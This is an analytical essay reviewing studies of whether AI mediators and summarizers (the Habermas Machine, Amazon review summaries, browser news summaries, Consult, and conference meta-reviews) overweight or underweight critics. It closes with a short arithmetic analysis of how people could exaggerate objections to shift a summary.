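The most direct evidence that objections can gain extra weight comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI mediator that writes a statement on behalf of a small group, collects the members' criticisms, and then writes a revised statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. People in the minority influenced the first statements in proportion to their numbers, but had a disproportionately large influence on the revised statements.

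### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked online, usually in groups of five, and never spoke to each other. The machine dealt with each person separately, like a mediator who meets each side in private before proposing a deal. The questions concerned British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each one took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member wrote an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
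2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. Software held a simulated election with these predicted rankings, giving every member an equal vote, and kept the winner. The machine repeated steps 2 to 4 until it had four winners.
5. The members ranked the four statements themselves, and the top one became the group's first statement.
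6. Each member privately wrote a critique of it.
7. The machine drafted new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first statement. After more simulated elections, the members ranked the results.
8. The members chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The real and simulated elections both used the *Schulze method*, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head always wins.

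Tessler and colleagues trained both models on data from earlier participants so that the AI mediator would produce statements people endorse. They did not train it to give minorities any particular weight.

### From 0.29 to 0.36

The team estimated weight from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each question, they embedded a plain "yes" answer, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and its opposite, then drew a line between the two. Every opinion and statement on that question then has a position along the line.

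Next, they treated each group statement as a mixture of its members' opinions:

statement's position = w₁ × (member 1's position) + … + w₅ × (member 5's position)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The team used regression to find the weights that best fitted many groups at once, then added up the minority members' weights. The team counted members as part of the minority if their rating of the proposal before the discussion fell on the less popular side of neutral.

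| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members | 29% | 71% |
| Weight in first statements | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Weight in revised statements | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Representation ratio in revised statements | 1.24 | 0.90 |

Each minority member therefore had about 1.4 times as much influence on the revised statement as each of the others. The estimated weight of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.03, so the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.42. At the low end, the minority would have hardly any extra weight.

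On a scale where the minority's average opinion is 0 and everyone else's is 100, a typical first statement would sit at 71 and a revised one at 64, still nearer the majority. The ratio of 1.24 is based on a statement's position, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.7 in the street example, which is based on counting sentences.

### Why the revision favoured the minority

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it, and the machine then revises the text to address those criticisms. For example, five residents might discuss the street closure, with four in favour and a first statement that supports it. The supporters would have little to add, while the opponent might ask for an exception for ambulances. If the machine then made a substantive change, it would probably be to add that exception.

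On this account, the extra weight comes from the procedure, not from a tendency in the model to favor objections. The first statements support this, because the same models gave minorities no extra weight when they worked from the opinions alone.

This explanation is still partly a guess, because the article does not compare the critiques that majority and minority members wrote. One experiment it describes could help test the explanation. In it, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some that the machine wrote using the critiques and others that it wrote without them. People preferred the statements that used the critiques, so they were not simply favouring whatever they saw last. But the article reports only these preferences, not how much weight each set of statements gave the minority. A second draft might move towards the middle even without critiques, and comparing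 the minority's weight in the two sets would show whether it does.

An example from the study's supplementary material fits the team's account. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a group that discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The first statement was mainly against it. The one dissenter stopped taking part at the critique stage, and the revised statements changed only minor details. This is only one case, and other groups may have gone differently.

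The 0.36 averages over minorities that favoured a proposal and minorities that opposed it, so the result concerns dissent, not negativity. However, dissenters of either kind become critics in the critique round, because they have the most reason to dislike the draft.

### Did the majority mind?

In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. Minority members alone can't account for this. About 77% of discussions began with some disagreement, and minorities in those discussions averaged 29% of the members, so they made up roughly 22% of all participants. Even if all of them preferred the revised statement, more than half of the other participants must have preferred it too. But some of those others were in groups that agreed from the start, so we can't tell from these figures how often majorities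 in divided groups preferred revisions that gave more weight to the minority.

The voting procedure is also somewhat reassuring, because a majority that disliked a concession could have ranked a less conciliatory revision higher, if there was one.

Participants' own views moved towards the majority, even though the revised statements moved towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues compared people's ratings before and after the discussions and found that the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the initial minority in 20% to 26%. Agreement within groups rose by about eight points on a scale where a four-to-one split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. This is equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the larger side.

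So a minority can gain weight in the statement while losing supporters in the group. This may be because dissenters find the majority's position easier to accept once it includes a concession to them. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings followed the initial views of the rest of their group, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Simply reading and rating each other's opinions, without mediation, did not change agreement among 372 people.

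Minority views sometimes gained support as well. The team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

### What the outside judges saw

A separate experiment compared the AI mediator with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member received some training, wrote statements for the other five, and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time.

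Another 155 people who had not taken part then judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly.

The judges saw only the initial statements, because the human mediators had no critique round. Minorities had no extra weight in those statements, so this result doesn't show whether readers would notice the extra weight in the revised ones. How outsiders would see the revised statements is an open question, and it matters because a group statement is often meant for people outside the group.

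### Five people, one model and one line

In a group of five, the minority is one or two people, and a model can easily respond to everything they write. A thousand participants would produce a thousand critiques, which the model would have to condense, and rare objections could disappear. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports lower scores for minorities, but it had no critique round and measured representation differently, so its results don't contradict the 0.36.

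The machine also uses an old writing model, a version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The team collected its data between January and August 2023. A newer model is not necessarily better at every part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team prompted but did not train for the task, predicted people's rankings less accurately than the machine's much smaller model. That comparison does not show how a current model would revise a statement after criticism.

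The measure has only one dimension, a line from yes to no, and doesn't capture much of what people care about. Positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the ratings people gave, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. In the discussion of compulsory voting, the machine proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had mentioned. The measure can't show whose view that proposal represents.

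A revised statement can also seem to give the minority more weight just because it is vaguer. Suppose a first statement clearly supports closing the street, and the revision adds that "the council should consider all the effects carefully". The revision is closer to the middle, so the regression estimate of the minority's weight rises, even though the revision includes none of the minority's objections. People's preference for the revised statements doesn't rule this out, because a vaguer statement can be easier to endorse. Researchers could check by counting how many of the minority's specific points appear before and after revision.

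The experiments also relied on participants to give their real opinions, and no policy was at stake. Someone who knew that critiques change the group statement would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

### Averages and guarantees

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the minority has influence only on average. The Schulze method can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, so dissenters in a particular group may have no influence. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins.

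One proposed rule gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it and those make up more than 70% of the total. With five people and 16 candidate statements, one dissenter could block any statement they liked less than 13 others. Two dissenters could block any statement they both liked less than the same ten others. The rule protects minorities from the statements they most dislike, but it doesn't give them a fixed share of the text.

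Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the researchers' standard. Statements that a model wrote to express common ground came close to meeting it, but were further from it when the model was poorly matched to the population. The drafting may therefore protect minorities more than the vote does. This would help explain how the Habermas Machine's revisions could lean towards the minority even though its voting rule favours the majority.

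### Agreement as the goal

Other critics reject the machine's aim. Tessler and colleagues named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a reply by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not want people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine overemphasizes agreement, confines people to private writing and leaves them only to produce and rate opinions. A language model also drafted the discussion questions, which the researchers then screened. Oleart and Palomo Hernández extend the criticism to European politics in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025).

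Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He asks whether the machine only finds "a linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions.

In a critique round, a machine built to win endorsement would probably give extra weight to objections it can meet without losing supporters, and little to those it can't. For example, a statement in favour of closing a street can easily add an exception for ambulances. Giving way to a resident who thinks the council has no right to close public roads would lose the statement's supporters. The average of 0.36 doesn't show how much weight each kind of objection received.

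According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design. People who assume that software is neutral may not ask whether a revision favours anyone. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh raise the separate issue of who has most to lose, which is relevant to whether 0.36 is too high.

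Tessler and Bakker have accepted part of the criticism. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a public event in February 2025 where Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" and said it loses some of the emotional cues and personal bonds of a meeting. They also acknowledged a risk that such a system could favour majority opinions. They had measured the opposite in the revised statements, but the worry is reasonable for larger groups or a process without critiques.

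*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by the same researchers and others, repeats the finding that the machine over-weighted minorities after the critiques. The essay notes that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, and concedes that the embedding measure handles new compromises poorly. For larger groups, it suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in stages. Nobody knows whether a minority's extra weight would grow at each stage or disappear. If one dissenter sat at every table, each table might make a small concession, or the objection might be lost at all of them.

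### A successor without a critique round

No replication of the 0.36 figure seems to have appeared by late 2026, although the original data are public. The closest successor changes the procedure too much to count as a replication. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Bakker, describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, can propose a group statement and ranks the statements that other agents propose. The site applies the Schulze method to the rankings.

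The new site has no critique round. Users who disagree with something can edit what their agent wrote, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The Habermas Machine asked every participant for a critique, whereas a dissenter on the new site has no further influence on the text without taking the initiative.

Agents may also understate dissent before anyone combines the opinions. Agents that had not interviewed their user about the topic wrote more similar opinions than agents that had (average similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.65, respectively). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Differences between the users could explain some of the gap, since only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic.

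One comparison by Low and colleagues bears on minority weight, though they did not measure it. They had a model write two sets of candidate statements, one setting out different policy directions and the other emphasizing distinctive minority positions, and let the agents choose a winner from each set. Two AI judges then assessed whether each agent's user would feel better represented by the winner or by an ordinary one-step summary. In clear verdicts, the two judges favored the winners from the policy set 24% and 36% of the time, and those from the minority set only 14% and 23% of the time. Emphasizing minority positions from the outset made the statements less widely acceptable, whereas the Habermas Machine's revisions gave minorities more weight and were also more popular. This may be because people had told the machine in their critiques which changes they wanted. Low and colleagues'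 result also relies on AI judgments, which are a weak substitute for the votes of real participants.

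## Do AI summaries of reviews, news, consultations and peer reviews favour the critics?

The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight only after it had asked everyone for criticism. Most AI summaries skip that step. A shop, browser or government department feeds existing texts to a model and uses the output. Researchers and journalists have checked such summaries in several settings. Some checks found that the summaries favoured critics, and others found the opposite, in large part because they measured different things.

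### Amazon's board game and its backpack

Amazon began putting AI summaries of customer reviews on its product pages in August 2023. Four months later, reporters compared dozens of the summaries with the reviews underneath. Bloomberg Law announced the result in *Amazon’s AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023), and The Star ran the full article as *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*.

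The clearest case is the board game Brass Birmingham, which had 4.7 stars out of 5 from more than 500 shoppers. Its summary had three sentences, and the last one reported "mixed opinions on ease of use". The reporters found only four reviews that a reader could interpret as critical of the game's ease of use. With 500 shoppers,

representation ratio = (1/3) ÷ (4/500) ≈ 42

The opponents in the street example had a ratio of 2.7. But the ratio of 42 is probably too high, because many Amazon customers leave only a star rating, which gives them no way to complain about ease of use. If only 100 of the 500 had written a review, the ratio among those who wrote would be about 8.

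The reporters counted complaints for three other products:

| Product | Ratings | Complaint | Customers who made it | Share of ratings | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass Birmingham | Over 500 | Ease of use | 4 | Under 1% | Yes |
| Penn tennis balls | Over 4,300 | Smell | 7 | About 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars | Over 3,000 | Rusting lids | 16 | About 0.5% | Yes |
| A backpack | 21,315 | Cheap straps | Over 900 | About 4% | No |

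The complaint about the backpack was at least five times as common as any of the others, but it was the only one left out. A summarizer that consistently favoured critics would have kept it. These cases look more like erratic selection that can highlight a rare complaint or drop a common one. The reporters also found more obvious errors, such as a summary that called an inversion table for back pain a desk.

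Amazon sorts comments by topic, which may explain some of the exaggeration. The page for the tennis balls had buttons for "quality", "value" and "smell". People rarely praise the smell of a tennis ball, so most of the few reviews that mention it will be complaints. Similarly, "mixed opinions" could accurately describe the few people who mentioned the game's ease of use but give a misleading picture of its buyers as a whole. This is a guess, since sellers told Bloomberg that they couldn't see how the system works.

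The cases are also a poor guide to how often critics get too much weight. The article gives no tally for the dozens of summaries, and sellers have a reason to report summaries that exaggerate faults but none to report summaries that omit them. Lesley Hensell, who advises Amazon sellers, described a client's garden product with 1,400 ratings of four or five stars. Its summary mentioned that some buyers found the quality poor, although critical feedback made up less than 2% of the ratings.

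Amazon replied that the summaries helped customers find what they wanted and increased sellers' sales. It said it had heard very few concerns and that sellers could contact its support team. Sales could rise overall while falling for particular products, and higher sales don't show whether complaints appear in the summaries in proportion to their frequency in the reviews. Hensell said emailing the support team was often futile and asked for a proper way to dispute a summary.

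Amazon's shoppers can now also ask an assistant called Alexa for Shopping specific questions about the reviews, such as how easy a product is to return, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe. A shopper who asks whether the tennis balls smell should hear about the seven complaints, however rare, so the weight a review deserves depends partly on the question. No one appears to have repeated Bloomberg's comparison on Amazon's current summaries, so the 2023 cases are evidence about an early version of the system.

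A more systematic check of a different review summarizer found few distortions. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) compared summaries of 341 products with about 50,000 reviews before launch. 84% of the summaries had no errors, and only five exaggerated or understated customers' overall sentiment. However, the paper counted errors in both directions together. It also counted a summary as free of errors if it covered every aspect of the product with the right sentiment, so a sentence based on four complaints could have passed.

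### One review in, one summary out

A summarizer can favour praise or criticism even when summarizing a single review, by changing the review's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then labelled every review and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

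The label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so Alessa and colleagues concluded that the models tend to downplay praise.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures, because they are shares of all summaries. A model can tone down praise only in a review that contains praise, so the number of positive reviews limits how often this can happen. The rate that matters is

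rate of softening = share of all summaries that changed ÷ share of reviews that began with that tone

GPT-3.5 Turbo turned positive reviews neutral in 7.4% of all summaries and negative reviews neutral in 3.9%, but whether it softened praise or criticism at a higher rate depends on how many reviews of each kind there were. If 75% of the reviews were positive and 15% negative, it would have softened 7.4 ÷ 75 ≈ 10% of the positive reviews and 3.9 ÷ 15 = 26% of the negative ones. If each kind made up 45%, it would have softened 16% of the positive reviews and 9% of the negative ones.

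Each model therefore has a break-even point, at which the two rates are equal:

| Model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Break-even number of positive reviews per negative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 21.2% | 6.9% | 3.1 |

A model softened criticism at a higher rate than praise if the sample had more positive reviews per negative one than the last column shows. Online reviews are usually mostly positive, so this was probably true of the first three models and may have been true of Phi-3 Mini. Complete reversals also support this conclusion, because all four models turned negative reviews positive more often than they turned positive reviews negative, even though there were probably far fewer negative reviews.

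The rates at which neutral reviews became positive or negative can be compared without correction, because both changes start from the same reviews. Neutral reviews became positive in 1.6% to 2.6% of all summaries and negative in 0.5% to 0.8%. The change to positive was two to five times as common, depending on the model.

The same models did the opposite with news when Alessa and colleagues tested them on 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Neutral interviews became negative in 7.3% to 8.6% of all summaries and positive in 2.0% to 2.9%. A general bias towards negativity can't explain both results. The models may drift towards the usual tone of a genre, which is favourable in product reviews and gloomy in news.

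A changed label is not always a mistake, though. In one example, a buyer writes at length in praise of a tablet's apps, speed and looks, then complains about its storage and says they are returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative. Since the buyer was returning the tablet, the negative summary arguably conveyed their verdict more accurately than the neutral label did.

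Asking for neutrality made little difference. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment, the label changed in 15.2% of the reviews, compared with 14.5% without that instruction, and in 21.0% of the interviews, compared with 21.9%.

### Calmer news

Newer systems also soften criticism in news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* is an audit of the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet. The researchers took articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, and obtained summaries from all three browsers for 13,777 of them. That made 41,331 summaries. Software then rated the articles and summaries for negativity, anger and fear:

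| | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These percentages account for how many articles were negative to begin with, so they avoid the problem with the Amazon figures. The browsers differed most on anger, which Edge reduced in 73% of angry articles and Comet in 42%. Fear was the most resistant to reduction. Comet reduced it in 17% of fearful articles and added it to 14% of articles that had none. This resembles the old ChatGPT result, in which threats were more likely than other complaints to be kept in retelling, although the audit measured tone and not which facts were kept.

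The negativity measure has only two categories, negative and not negative, so it can't show whether favourable articles lost some of their warmth too. The audit's political ratings help here, because they cover articles on both sides:

| Party | Favourable articles that got a more neutral summary | Hostile articles that got a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| Republicans | 41.2% | 22.6% |

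The browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often, but they toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism. The researchers' closer reading suggests that this gap may come from how journalists express approval and hostility, not from a political preference in the models. Either way, the browsers made favourable articles less positive as well as making hostile ones less negative.

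An article also usually has one author rather than a group, and the audit compares it only with its own summary. If a browser's summary softens an angry column about a street closure, readers may take the objections less seriously, but this doesn't involve weighing opponents against supporters. The audit is good evidence that summaries soften articles, but it provides no evidence about whether a summary of many people's views would give critics their share.

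### Who counts as a minority in a deliberation

DeliberationBank, the collection of opinions behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, comes much closer to that question. It contains 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten topics such as tipping and online identity. Five models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, and those ratings were used to train the model that scored the 18 summarizers.

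For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined "minority" in two ways, and the lower scores for minorities depend on the definition.

Under one definition, participants were in the minority if they answered "yes" when asked whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" formed the comparison group.

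The other definition used software to find unusual content. The software turned each opinion into an embedding and compared how crowded the area around it was with the areas around its 20 nearest neighbours. An opinion in a sparse area next to dense clusters got a high score. On tariffs, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of supporters, opponents and neutral participants separately, 108 people in all. On AI, where there were no sides, they first sorted the opinions into eight topics. One participant with an unusual opinion favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Another uses AI to help ferment kombucha.

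Neither definition picks out the smaller side of a debate. If 25% of participants opposed tariffs for ordinary reasons, most of them could fall outside both minorities. The software's method is also designed to take the same proportion of each side, so an unusual supporter counts as much as an unusual opponent. The results therefore can't show whether summaries leave out objections.

The gaps between self-described minorities and everyone else are large enough to matter. The largest, in how well a summary represented them, was 0.08. The models' overall scores, which average four qualities, differed by about as much, from 0.550 for the weakest to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Switching to a better model may therefore raise a summary's score by less than being in the minority lowers it.

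### Objections that fit no theme

Governments often use AI to count themes in consultation responses before anyone writes a summary. Because the output is a tally, it should keep each theme in proportion. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest public test of the British tool Consult, a trial by its developers on the Scottish cosmetic procedures consultation, which drew about 2,000 responses.

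Consult draws up a list of themes from all the responses, officials amend and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response. Six experts checked every assignment. The evaluation scored agreement with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of the correct themes that the tool found with the share of its choices that were correct:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/share found + 1/share correct)

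If an expert thinks a response has two themes and Consult finds only one of them, the shares are 0.5 and 1 and the score is 0.67. Consult's average score was 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult did nearly as well as a second person. However, the experts saw Consult's choices before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

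Across the six questions, themes moved about one place or less in the ranking on average after the corrections, but even a small move can change which theme comes first. On one question, Consult ranked a theme with 318 responses first and another with 277 second. After the corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250. On each of two other questions, one theme moved five places.

Consult handled points outside the approved list of themes less well. Reviewers used the label "Other", for a relevant reason not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as giving none. This error could leave out unusual arguments on either side, both objections and arguments in favour.

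Reviewers later felt that Consult's original, longer list had included most of these missing points. If they are right, many were lost when the tool and the officials shortened the list, before the model assigned any themes. Makinson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping more of the long list.

Some reviewers also chose "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative responses. The process kept the theme wording neutral. A neutral theme such as "training requirements" can include both people who want more training and people who think the rules already require too much. A count of that theme shows how many people raised the subject but not how many objected, so high agreement with experts doesn't show whether critics are represented in proportion to their numbers.

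The same limit applies to a larger test, described in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Its F1 scores against two groups of experts were 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The team also read responses from "stakeholders" in detail by hand. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives those respondents closer human attention than the rest, however the AI treats their responses.

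Nesta, a British innovation charity, discussed Consult with 144 people and found most were comfortable with it, partly because people oversee it and it makes no decisions. But the Scottish reviewers hoped they would not have to check every response in future. Demand for Consult already exceeds capacity, which will add to the pressure to check less. If officials check only a sample, they will usually miss an unlisted objection that only one response raises.

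### Rejections in peer review

At large machine learning conferences, several referees review each paper, and a senior researcher then writes a *meta-review* that weighs their reports and recommends a decision. A model that writes a meta-review therefore has to give a verdict as well as summarize. Two studies seem to disagree about whether such models favour critics.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, took 508 papers that the conference ICLR had accepted in 2024. They altered the reviews and had GPT-4o write new meta-reviews with a score from 1 to 10. They repeated this with three prompts, which asked for only an overall score, for separate scores on each quality of the paper, or for brief reasons in the conference's format:

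| Change to the reviews | Overall score only | Separate scores | Conference format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict becomes "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 |
| Hostile tone added | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| False criticism added | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.42 |

The team concludes that a "strong reject" can overshadow all other feedback, but the measured effect is less dramatic. The largest drop in the experiment is about what simple averaging would produce if one review had changed. When one of four reviewers moves from 8 to 1, the average score falls by 1.75, and a move from 6 to 1 lowers it by 1.25. In the team's notation, however, all the reviews of a paper change at once, which would lower the average much more. With separate scores the drop almost disappeared, although the model still accepted fewer papers.

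Another limitation is that the researchers turned positive verdicts into strong rejections but never turned negative ones into strong acceptances. A model that follows any strong verdict, good or bad, would therefore give the same results as one that follows mainly critical verdicts.

The team suggests that scores rose after hostile or false criticism because the model mistook harshness for thoroughness. But scores also rose, by 0.06 to 0.48, when the researchers made the papers themselves worse by exaggerating their claims, hiding their methods or adding typing errors. The cause may be something common to all the changes, such as GPT-4o having written the altered texts. The team notes that models tend to prefer their own writing.

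Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied real meta-reviews from ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each meta-review a model had written, and counted it as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%, as it was for nearly half of those in 2025. Among papers with similar average scores, similar disagreement among referees and the same subject area, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance. That is the difference between a 50% chance of acceptance and a chance of about 55%.

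This seems to favour authors over critical referees, but AI assistance may not have caused it. Sharma and colleagues point out that senior researchers may use AI for straightforward acceptances and write difficult rejections themselves. More lenient people may also be more likely to use AI.

When the same team had GPT-4o write meta-reviews without human help, it was harsh. It read all the reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 19.1% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. This is compatible with the other study's finding that people who use AI are lenient, because they apparently don't simply follow its recommendation.

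GPT-4o may have been harsh without giving critical referees too much weight. The conference had accepted all 44 papers that the model recommended, which suggests that it recognised the strongest papers but set its threshold for acceptance too high. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may not know how people use the scale, on which an 8 officially means only "accept" but in practice marks a very good paper. Researchers could test this by telling the model how many papers to accept. If it then picked the same papers as people do, the harshness would come from its threshold and not from the weight it gave to objections.

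Models are lenient when they review papers themselves. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of its quality. *Gen-Review* (2025) also found that AI-written reviews favoured positive outcomes, and that with a neutral prompt only 35 of them gave the score just below the acceptance threshold. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares 18,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, in which models gave an average score of 4.43 and people 4.13. These findings are about the reviews, not summaries of them, but if referees rely on AI, some criticism may be missing before anyone writes a meta-review.

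### Why the results differ

| Setting | What the researchers or reporters measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product pages (The Star) | Whether a complaint appears, against the number of people who made it | Rare complaints included in three cases, a commoner one left out in another |
| Single product reviews (Alessa and colleagues) | Tone before and after | Praise and criticism both softened, criticism probably at a higher rate |
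| Single news interviews (Alessa and colleagues) | Tone before and after | Neutral interviews more often became negative than positive |
| News articles in browsers | Tone before and after | Less negative, with favourable articles flattened too |
| Public deliberation | How well summaries represent people with minority views | Minorities under-represented, criticism not tested |
| Consultation themes (Makinson and colleagues) | Agreement with experts on themes | Common themes mostly right, unlisted points often lost, criticism not tested |
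| Meta-reviews by a model, with altered verdicts (Li and colleagues) | Change in the overall score | Strong rejections lowered it, by an amount that depended on the prompt |
| Meta-reviews by a model alone (Sharma and colleagues) | Share of papers accepted | Harsher than people |
| Meta-reviews by people with AI help (Sharma and colleagues) | Odds of acceptance at similar scores | More lenient than people without AI |

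The findings on Amazon's summaries and those in DeliberationBank are the hardest to reconcile. Both kinds of summary condensed hundreds or thousands of inputs, yet Amazon's included seven complaints about tennis balls among 4,300 ratings, while DeliberationBank's tended to leave out unusual opinions about tariffs among 1,000. The format may explain the difference. Amazon's summaries of the board game and the mason jars both ended with a sentence that began "However, some". If Amazon's system reserves a place for a drawback, as a pros-and-cons template does, it gives each critic more weight the fewer critics there are, whereas a summary of opinions about tariffs has no reserved place for an unusual argument.

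The Habermas Machine's critique round also reserves a place for objections, and the minority's weight rose to 0.36 in that round. In the 13-model fairness test, where the models simply summarized eight reviews, most of the models examined gave dissenting critics less coverage than average. These results fit the idea that critics get more weight when the format reserves a place for objections. But nobody has varied the format while keeping the inputs the same, so other differences between the systems could also explain the results.

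Another obstacle is that the reporters who checked Amazon's summaries, unlike Consult's developers and Sharma and colleagues, did not compare the model with people doing the same job. A human editor who had to describe Brass Birmingham in three sentences, one of them about a drawback, might well have chosen ease of use as the drawback too. In that case, the excess weight would come from the assignment and not from the model.

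Most of these checks also don't measure what readers conclude. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on how shoppers combine AI summaries with individual reviews, cites a study in which AI summaries led readers to see polarized social media threads as balanced. When the researchers displayed the percentage of commenters who agreed, readers no longer had to guess how common each view was, but they also conformed more to the majority.

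## How could people exploit a summarizer that favours objections?

If people learn that a summarizer gives objections extra weight, they have a reason to object even if they don't mean it. A resident could exaggerate an objection, pose as an objector, split one complaint into several, or send the same complaint under many names. Investigators have documented mass submissions under false or automated identities in public consultations. The other three tactics are mostly inferred from how summarizers work. No published case seems to show any of the four changing an AI summary, so the evidence about their effects comes from arithmetic and one set of experiments with planted texts.

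### Five scores and two rules

Suppose five residents score the street closure from 0 (leave the street open) to 10 (ban cars at all hours), and their honest scores are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each wants the summary to report a group position as close as possible to their own. A summarizer doesn't normally calculate a group score, but its text can still be placed on a scale from "no" to "yes", and researchers measured the Habermas Machine's statements this way.

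If the summary reports the mean, honest scores give 5.6. The resident whose honest score is 2 can lower the mean to 5.2 by reporting 0. The median, or middle score, stays at 6 because the exaggerated score is still the lowest of the five.

Now suppose that anyone who objects to the draft summary counts twice:

| Who counts double | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Honest | 5.6 | 6 |
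| Nobody | The 2 becomes a 0 | 5.2 | 6 |
| The resident at 2 | Honest | 5.0 | Between 5 and 6 |
| The resident at 2 | The 2 becomes a 0 | 4.3 | Between 5 and 6 |
| The residents at 2 and 8 | Honest | 5.4 | 6 |
| Everyone | Honest | 5.6 | 6 |

Double weight makes exaggeration more rewarding under the mean, because each exaggerated point now moves the result by 0.33 instead of 0.2. The median is still hard to shift by exaggerating, but residents can now shift it by pretending to object. The resident at 8 could be content with the draft but complain that it is too timid, which would bring the median back up to 6 and raise the mean from 5.0 to 5.4.

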